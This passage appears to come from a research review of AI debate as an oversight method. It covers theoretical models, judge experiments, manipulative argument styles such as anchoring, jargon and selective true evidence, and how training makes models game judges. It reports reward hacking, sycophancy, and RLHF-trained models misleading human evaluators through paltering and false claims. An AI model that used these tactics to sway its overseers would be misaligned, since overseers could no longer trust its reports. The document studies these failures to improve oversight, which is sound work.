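These economic models place no limit on how much the persuaders can say. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey study what happens when the judge has limited patience. In their *feature debates*, the world is a long list of facts, or features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates on these by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.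 Debaters cannot lie about features, because an opponent could expose the lie and the judge could check it, so the model covers only truthful persuasion.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, a debater's best strategy is to give the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With one more relevant feature, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate does especially badly.

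Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a secure program has ten components, all of which must be secure for the program to be secure, and the judge thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of being secure. In a debate with five turns each, the honest debater shows that five components are secure, while the opponent mentions only irrelevant facts. The judge has no information about the other five, so she gives the program a probability of 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent, of being secure.

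This result depends on a judge who ignores why the debaters chose the features they did. Kovařík and Carey's judge applies Bayes' rule to what she sees but infers nothing from what the debaters leave out, which is selection neglect. The opponent would have pointed out any insecure component, so its silence is strong evidence that all the components are secure. A judge who drew that inference would get the right answer, provided the opponent knew the program well enough to find a flaw.

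Other debates are unstable, meaning that the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Suppose the question is whether a conviction still stands after a series of appeals, each of which reversed the one before. A judge who thinks further appeals are unlikely will be confident after the debaters reveal each ruling, and will change her mind when they reveal the next.

A debater can also use distracting evidence. The drug persuader could truthfully mention that a patient taking the old drug died during a trial, and the opponent would have to use a turn to explain that he died because a car hit him. If such facts take longer to explain than to mention, the honest side runs out of turns. Debate theorists also worry about *obfuscated arguments*, which are long and contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

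Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate in both orders as a check. In their model, speaking second is never a disadvantage. If reversing the order moves the judge's final belief from 30 to 70 per cent, one of those beliefs must be at least 20 points from the truth. A large difference is therefore a warning sign, but a debate can also fail without one, as in the example of the secure program, where the judge ends at 3 per cent whoever speaks first.

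Order makes no difference when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the ten trials are. The judge's final log-odds are then

*p*₀ + *E*₁(*N*) − *E*₂(*N*),

where *p*₀ is her starting log-odds and *E*₁(*N*) and *E*₂(*N*) are the combined strengths of the best *N* pieces of evidence on each side. If each debater may show four trials, the two sides cancel out and the judge stays at 50 per cent. With five each, the persuader runs out first and she falls to 40 per cent for the new drug. She needs six each to reach 31 per cent.

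A short debate can lead the judge to favour the side with weaker evidence overall, because debaters use their strongest evidence first. Suppose two large trials each make the new drug three times as likely to be the safer one, while ten smaller trials each favour the old drug by a factor of 1.5. If each side may show two trials, a judge who starts at even odds will put the chance that the new drug is safer at 80 per cent. If she saw all twelve, she would put it at 13.5 per cent. The length limit misleads her even though the opponent made no mistake and she correctly weighed everything she saw.

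Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but suggest modelling one kind as a judge who starts with the wrong beliefs, like the judge who trusts newer medicines. They warn that failures that occur only in the worst cases of their model could become normal with such a judge.

### Experiments with true pixels

Irving and colleagues tested a debate of this kind in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The dishonest debater could choose genuine pixels that made the digit look like another one. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and it was not trained further during the debates.

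| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate if the liar names its digit in advance | Honest debater's win rate if the liar does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater usually won, even though half of the pixels came from a debater trying to mislead the judge. Making the liar name its digit in advance helped the honest debater a lot, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels resembled. The second speaker also had an advantage. With six pixels and the digit named in advance, the honest debater won 90.4 per cent of the time when it went second and 87.4 per cent when it went first.

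Most successful lies involved eights and nines. For example, the liar could often make a 5 look like an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because of the rules. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so the honest debater could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line, even though it had identified the flaw in the liar's case.

A follow-up in 2026 compared debate with consultancy, which the original experiment had not done. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge only four. In consultancy, a single agent chose which label to defend and picked all four cells. In debate, an opponent picked two of the four. The researchers also varied how hard the agents optimised. The weakest agents picked cells at random, the strongest picked the best available cells for their purpose, and those in between picked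 at random from their better options.

When the judge did not learn, consultants chose the correct label less often as they optimised harder. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because a strong consultant could find the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy rose at first as the consultant selected clearer evidence, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Confirmation bias* describes a similar result with language models, in which stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate.

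Debate held up much better. With the strongest agents, the first debater's choice of label was 5 to 23 points more accurate than the consultant's. But when the two debaters were equally strong, debate never beat randomly chosen cells by more than about 3 points. The opponent prevented the first debater from exploiting the judge but hardly helped the judge learn more from the images.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that each procedure produced, together with the correct labels. If the judge could also see which label the agent was defending, it identified about 94 per cent of the handwritten digits correctly under both consultancy and the shorter form of debate. The judge had learned to trust the agent's label most of the time but to penalise it when the cells showed that it was false.

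The two experiments reflect different views of what makes a good test. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters requires knowing the right answers, which would not be available in real oversight. The follow-up paper argues that an untrained judge makes it impossible to tell whether debate works for the reasons the theory gives. The fixed-judge results are more relevant to judges with biases that can't be trained away, and they suggest that an opponent mainly limits exploitation. But random cells from a simple picture are already fairly informative. Random sentences from the medical literature would tell a judge much less, which leaves more room for an opponent to help.

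### Measuring whether a procedure favours the truth

Researchers often compare procedures by how accurate the judge's verdicts are. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task tested. But it points out that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

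Accuracy also depends on how honest the AI systems already are. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system tells her. If the system usually chooses to defend the right answer, she will usually be right, even though she provides no oversight at all. They propose measuring the *agent score difference* instead, which is how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

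ASD = log *p*_true − log *p*_false.

Here *p*_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*_false is the probability that she gives the false answer after the system argues for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1, so the ASD is zero and the system has no incentive to be honest.

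In the drug case, a judge with selection neglect who hears only one side gives the old drug a probability of 92 per cent if shown its six trials, and the new drug 84 per cent if shown its four. The ASD, which measures the incentive to defend the right answer, is only about 0.10. If both sides debate and show all their trials once, it rises to 0.81. If they report every trial three times to a judge with correlation neglect, it rises to 2.43, even though her belief is less accurate. A procedure that makes judges overconfident can therefore score well on the ASD.

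Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the persuaders. They used a version of the ASD that runs from −2 to 2.

| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

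Debate did best, but its lead over a judge working alone was small, equivalent to raising the average probability of the right answer from about 81 to 85 per cent. Judges seemed much easier to mislead when they could question a consultant. The instructions may partly explain this, because the researchers told consultants, but not debaters, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The persuaders were also free to make false statements, and an opponent can refute a false step in a mathematics problem more easily than a misleading selection of true facts.

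## What experiments with human judges of AI debates found

In the best-known early experiments, a judge had to answer a hard question about a long story that only the two debaters could read. The debaters argued for different answers and quoted passages from the story. Hiding the story from the judge imitates the situation developers expect with advanced AI, in which the debaters know far more than the judge.

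Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions, though their judges also had some time to skim the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used longer debates, mostly between people, and showed the judge only the passages that the debaters quoted. Its judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Judges also became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

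These large gains probably arose in large part because only the debaters could read the story. A judge who hasn't read it learns something from almost any genuine quotation. A debater could mislead the judge by quoting an unrepresentative passage, but its opponent had the same story and could quote what was missing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering alone.

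### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge of these stories had little reason to prefer one answer before the debate began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges whose existing views gave them such a reason. The researchers screened 650 people, selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views, and asked both groups to assess claims about the disease. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific papers. A typical claim might compare how well homemade and surgical masks block airborne viruses.

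Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident she was. She could then question GPT-4o over three rounds, either in a debate, where two copies argued for opposite answers, or in a consultancy, where one copy argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was wrong about half the time. All the copies had relevant sources to cite. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

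| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Among mainstream judges it beat consultancy by 15.2 points, but about half of that lead came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics the lead was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate change claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

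The consultancy results show how easily a single consultant can move a judge in either direction. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who began with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate made judges less likely to abandon a right answer, at least among mainstream judges, who did so in 8.6 per cent of debates compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

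Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

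The debaters were free to make false statements, and a judge might expose one by asking about a citation. So the gain could come from opponents catching falsehoods, correcting misleading truths, or both, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Their 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and artificially grown embryo models. For each development, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then pairs of specific statements that fitted these beliefs. For example, a person who thinks no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to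 think that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned them.

About half of the participants held the false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. They wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither had the last word.

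| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

After a debate on the question they had to answer, 21 per cent of judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 per cent switched from right to wrong. Those with the false general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent. In consultancy, about as many people moved away from the truth as towards it, yet confidence rose more than in any other condition. The result for a different question on the same topic was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that people applied what they had learned to related questions.

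The improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent was significant, but the final figure is still not far above a coin toss. The people who judged debates started 10 points below those in consultancy and finished about 9 points ahead, but that final gap could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes than that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have.

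Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but did not tell the debaters about them. The debater assigned the false statement also had to defend the false general belief, so it often said what half of the judges already thought. But it couldn't tell which judges those were or tailor its arguments to them. It also had to defend claims that were plainly untrue. In one debate it argued that America could not have banned something that did not functionally exist, and its opponent pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. A persuader restricted to true statements would not have given its opponent a claim so easy to refute.

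### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups did better than individuals. They sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. Majority voting was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When confident judges' votes were given more weight, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The improvement after the debates was significant with both methods, and 65.3 per cent was the best result in any of the human conditions.

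Most of the improvement came from the debates rather than from majority voting. About 20 per cent of the individuals in these groups moved from wrong to right and 7 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. Voting increased the gain to about 19 points because it magnifies whichever way the judges lean, which reduced the groups' accuracy before the debates and raised it afterwards.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 52.0 per cent before the debate, 63.0 per cent after it and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. The rise after the debate was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In another condition, each person talked to two AI models that argued for different answers. Accuracy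 rose from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent after the debate and to 57.1 per cent after the discussion, but neither change was significant.

Confidence helped to identify which human verdicts to trust. Of the judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those who gave their confidence as at least 75 out of 100, 74 per cent were right. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts, but raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to just 75 per cent and left only 28 per cent of the verdicts.

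### AI judges

AI judges' accuracy improved much less. The table shows how accurate several of them were before and after reading the same debates, in tests where Carro and colleagues gave them no beliefs to adopt.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
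| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were significant. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could do little except persuade them to abandon correct answers. Gemma, a small open model, seems to have been unable to identify the better of two fluent arguments. Consultancy was no safer than debate, since it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84 to 77 per cent.

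To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold the false general belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that stuck to the false answer may only have been staying in character. AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did much better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where they were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 69.8 per cent for AI judges without such a role and 70.1 per cent for people.

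Panels of AI judges helped only when the judges differed from one another. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain, and neither did increasing a panel from three judges to seven. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges in these mixed panels also played people with different backgrounds, so the improvement could have come from the mix of models, the mix of roles or both.

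The copies tended to follow the majority, even when it was wrong. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and switched to it 27.8 per cent of the time. A bias that every judge shares is hard to average away, and it becomes harder if the judges also persuade each other to accept the biased answer.

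### When people check an AI's answer themselves

A judge who can look things up might not need an opposing debater. *Confirmation bias* examines how well people do when they question an AI system or research its answers. It begins with a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the model.

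The conversations suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. On a test of factual knowledge, people wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they did best when they wrote none. They may have been answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they did not. Doing so would make them more accurate than either the person or the model working alone, even if no one caught the model in a subtle mistake. It would stop helping once the model knew everything the person did. This is only a possible explanation, because harder questions may take more messages anyway. The pattern also did not appear in a second task about long stories.

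Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference. People who also read a short argument for each option were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. This was a very limited form of debate, since neither side replied to the other.

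In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked for several weeks through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its claims, but these produced no overall benefit. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

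Unlike in the consultancies described above, GPT-4 gave its best answer here, and participants knew that it was usually right, so it was reasonable to trust it by default. But their research did not help them judge when to stop trusting it. Truthful persuasion could make this problem worse, because looking up a palter only confirms that the statement is true. The experiment did not separate wrong answers built on true statements from wrong answers that contained false ones. Participants also had no opponent to suggest where to look.

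### Changing how one side presents its case

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, deliberately gave one debater a more manipulative style, which none of the experiments described above did. Each debate was about a detective story, with one AI debater accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The human judges had not read the story and had to decide who was guilty.

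In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a party. The thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Both details are true, so a debater accusing the colonel can emphasize the large pockets without saying anything false.

Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the events, each choosing facts that suited its side, then argued for their accusations, and finally gave a rebuttal. The researchers told them not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence. They wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then made 64 further versions by rewriting one side's arguments and rebuttal with one of four techniques:

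- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to a fact from its opening and treats it as the standard that all other evidence has to overcome.
- Jargon, in which it describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity, in which it argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies, in which it uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones.

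Half of the rewritten versions favoured the accusation against the culprit and the other half favoured the one against the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. They recruited 400 people and excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate for $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

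| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side used a technique | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker used one | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker used one | 149 | 50% |

The first speaker's share was 17 points higher when that speaker used a technique than when the opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the side using the technique. This is good evidence that the techniques as a whole had an effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

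Compared with ordinary debates, the techniques seem to have helped the second speaker by about 21 points and the first speaker not at all. The figure of 8.6 is based on the assumption that they help both speakers equally on the log-odds scale. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the apparent imbalance could be due to chance. Alternatively, the first speaker may already have won over most of the people it could.

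The estimates for the four techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged debates with each technique. There was also no evidence that one technique worked better than another. The experiment therefore does not establish that jargon, for example, sways human judges of debates.

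### Speaking first

Judges tended to side with whoever spoke first. Across all debates, 63 per cent of judges were right when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, compared with 41 per cent when it spoke second. This 22-point difference is larger than the effect of the techniques. In ordinary debates, the gap was wider, at 75 and 32 per cent. The AI judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tended to favour the second speaker instead.

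The human result needs some caution because Liu and colleagues never had the same debate judged in both speaking orders, which is the check that Kovařík and Carey recommend. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first speaker may have had the more convincing material in some of them. However, votes from readers of the website that published the mysteries do not suggest that one pair of stories was much easier than the other.

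### Noticing the technique

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had seemed biased in its style or reasoning, but they were poor at detecting the techniques. When one side used a technique, 55 per cent of judges reported bias, compared with 49 per cent of those who read an ordinary debate. Only 30 per cent correctly named the side that used a technique, and 11 per cent named the technique.

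Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique had chosen that side's suspect 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Noticing the technique may have made them more resistant to it. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so some may have named the side they had already decided against because they thought less of it.

Noticing the techniques did not make judges more accurate either. Those who identified the side using them were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. Half of the techniques supported the correct accusation, so a judge who distrusts a debater for its style will sometimes reject the truth. To benefit from noticing jargon, she has to set it aside and reconsider the evidence, which is harder than marking down the side that used it.

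Judges who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater using it. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more reliable. Judges in the detective debates had little basis for confidence, since only about 52 per cent of all verdicts were correct.

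Among the many judges who explained their decisions, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. Many of those who got it wrong had been impressed by the colonel's pockets. Yet across the stories, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using a technique 69 per cent of the time. One judge called the case against the colonel more persuasive because it drew attention to his large pockets. That debater had used verbosity, but the judge did not mention the argument's length.

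### How far the detective result reaches

Several features of the experiment make 8.6 points a poor estimate of how much manipulative presentation would matter in real oversight. First, Liu and colleagues selected the debates by showing each rewritten version to six AI judges. They kept a version only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Versions that failed went back for rewriting. The human judges therefore saw only techniques that had already worked on an AI judge, so the result probably overstates the effect of an ordinary attempt. The selection is still somewhat realistic, because an AI system trained to win would also keep what works.

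The techniques also differ in how clearly they count as truthful persuasion. Anchoring and jargon change the emphasis and wording but not the facts. Verbosity added another reason, with its own facts, so judges heard more true evidence from one side and were not necessarily wrong to give it some weight. Some of the fallacies changed more than the presentation. A debater using a straw man, for example, misstates its opponent's argument, which can amount to a false statement.

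The most important limit is that the researchers rewrote only one side's turns and left the other side's exactly as they had been in the ordinary debate. The opponent still made its own case, but it never said that the jargon added nothing or that the debater had ignored other possibilities. The experiment therefore shows that an opposing case alone did not cancel the effect of presentation, but it cannot show how much of that effect would remain after a good reply. The title's claim that cognitive biases compromise debate is stronger than this evidence supports.

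### Better on average, but still movable

These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and the study by Carro and colleagues tested whether judges were right more often after a debate than before it. Liu and colleagues tested whether changing one side's presentation changed the verdict. They did not ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so their results don't show whether debate helped.

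A rough calculation shows how debate can improve judges' accuracy overall even if manipulative presentation sways their verdicts. Judges of the COVID-19 debates went from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent correct. Suppose manipulative presentation would shift their verdicts by 8.6 points, as it did in the detective stories. If only the debater with the right answer used it, 78.7 per cent would be right. If only the debater with the wrong answer used it, 61.5 per cent would be right, slightly below their accuracy before the debate. If both sides used it equally often, accuracy would stay at about 70 per cent, and the effect would not show in the average. The two figures come from different tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration. But something similar happened in the detective experiment, where between 51 and 52 per cent of judges were right both with and without the techniques.

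A developer cannot assume that both debaters will exploit a judge's biases equally, because a debater with a weak case has more need to.

In the most important test, which no published experiment seems to have run, a debater who knows something about the judge's beliefs or habits would defend the wrong answer using only true statements. An equally capable opponent would read each turn and could answer both the evidence and its presentation. The question would have plenty of true evidence on each side, like the drug trials, so that the opponent could not win by finding a false statement. Human judges would also hear the same persuader with no opponent, and with an opponent that made its own case but could not reply. Comparing the three would show how much protection comes from hearing another side and how much comes from the reply.

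Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If a reply halved the 8.6-point shift, researchers would need about 2,000 judges in each of the two debate conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, those 4,000 judges would cost about $20,000.

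## What training against a judge does to arguments

Most of the persuaders described so far had an assigned side or an instruction to win. A model can also learn to exploit a judge's biases without either, because training reinforces whatever the judge scored highly. *Reward hacking* means earning a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors is called *judge hacking*.

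### Selection without intent

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to the question of which drug is safer. All the answers contain only true statements, but they differ in which trials they mention and how they describe those trials. Each answer has a truth quality *T*, which measures how well it would guide an unbiased judge, and an appeal *A*, which measures how strongly it happens to play on this judge's biases. The judge's score is *T* + *A*. *T* and *A* each vary across answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

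The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the winning answer scores about 3.5 points above average. Truth and appeal contribute equally to the variation, so the winner is about 1.8 points above average on each.

Now suppose that truth quality varies only half as much as appeal. If σ*ₜ* and σ*ₐ* are the two standard deviations and *m* is 2.5, the average gains are

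truth: *m*σ*ₜ*² / √(σ*ₜ*² + σ*ₐ*²), and appeal: *m*σ*ₐ*² / √(σ*ₜ*² + σ*ₐ*²).

With σ*ₜ* = 0.5 and σ*ₐ* = 1, selection raises truth quality by about 0.6 and appeal by about 2.2. The gains depend on the squares of the standard deviations, so halving the spread of truth quality cuts its share of the total gain from a half to a fifth. Writing more answers increases both gains but does not change that share. The best of 10,000 answers gains about 0.9 in truth quality and 3.4 in appeal. Truth quality could easily vary less than appeal when a model does not know the right answer, because all its attempts will be about equally poor but it can still word them in many ways.

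Nobody in this example tried to manipulate the judge. The model's answers varied by chance, and the developer kept the one the judge preferred. Reinforcement learning repeats this step many times and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the winners, so later answers appeal more to the judge even before selection.

The calculation assumes that truth and appeal add up, both follow a normal distribution, they are independent, and the judge makes no random errors. Random errors would shrink the gains in both truth and appeal, and averaging several scores from the same judge would restore both. The independence assumption matters more. If truth and appeal are independent, selection always improves truth at least a little. But leaving out unfavourable trials makes an answer more appealing and less informative, so the two may well be negatively correlated. If the correlation is −0.7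 in the second example, the winning answer's truth quality is about 0.3 points below average.

In real experiments, selecting the outputs a judge prefers has left accuracy flat in some cases and lowered it in others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them without seeing the official tests. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

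Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and scored them with a weaker judge. On visual logic puzzles, picking the highest-scoring solution from a larger set raised accuracy by about 20 points. On programming problems, doing so made the judge more likely to accept the chosen solution, but made that solution less likely to be correct. Both experiments measured only whether solutions were correct, so neither shows how selection affects answers that are accurate but slanted.

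### Training on human approval

An argument can appeal to a judge by agreeing with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained to predict human preferences do the same. Training against such a model can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic. The assistant can agree with someone without saying anything false by picking out the true points that support their view.

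Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided early evidence that training models for human approval makes their wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to check each program. The table shows the change in how often people approved of the model's work and how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

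| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless. Models trained with a reward for actual correctness misled people far less often when their output was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

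All the work in the table's last two columns was wrong, but the trained models did not always defend it with false statements. The question-answering model both invented evidence and picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues did not measure how much each tactic contributed.

The programs are closer to truthful persuasion. Evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program on average, and the researchers imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest official tests. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programs did pass those tests, but the evaluators showed selection neglect by treating a few easy tests as a fair sample of what the program had to do.

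The researchers also tried a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs written by a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. This fits the idea that training for approval can produce misleading work without anything like a plan to deceive, though the probe's failure cannot prove it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates false claims from misleading truths. The study used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant could see some or all of the products' features and the customer could see only their prices. It compared each of two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. After training, more than 80 per cent of replies received the top satisfaction rating.

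False and unsupported claims increased sharply. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed it was there 12 per cent of the time before training and 68 per cent afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, that rate rose from 21 to 85 per cent. The model's estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims, so training seems mainly to have weakened the link between what it represented as true and what it told customers.

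Paltering increased too, by 57.8 per cent, the largest rise among the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured. They also estimated how much worse customers' purchases turned out when a reply contained paltering, holding the other three kinds constant. After RLHF, this loss nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points on their measure of customer benefit, while the loss from unsupported claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. Paltering was then associated with more harm per reply than unsupported claims were.

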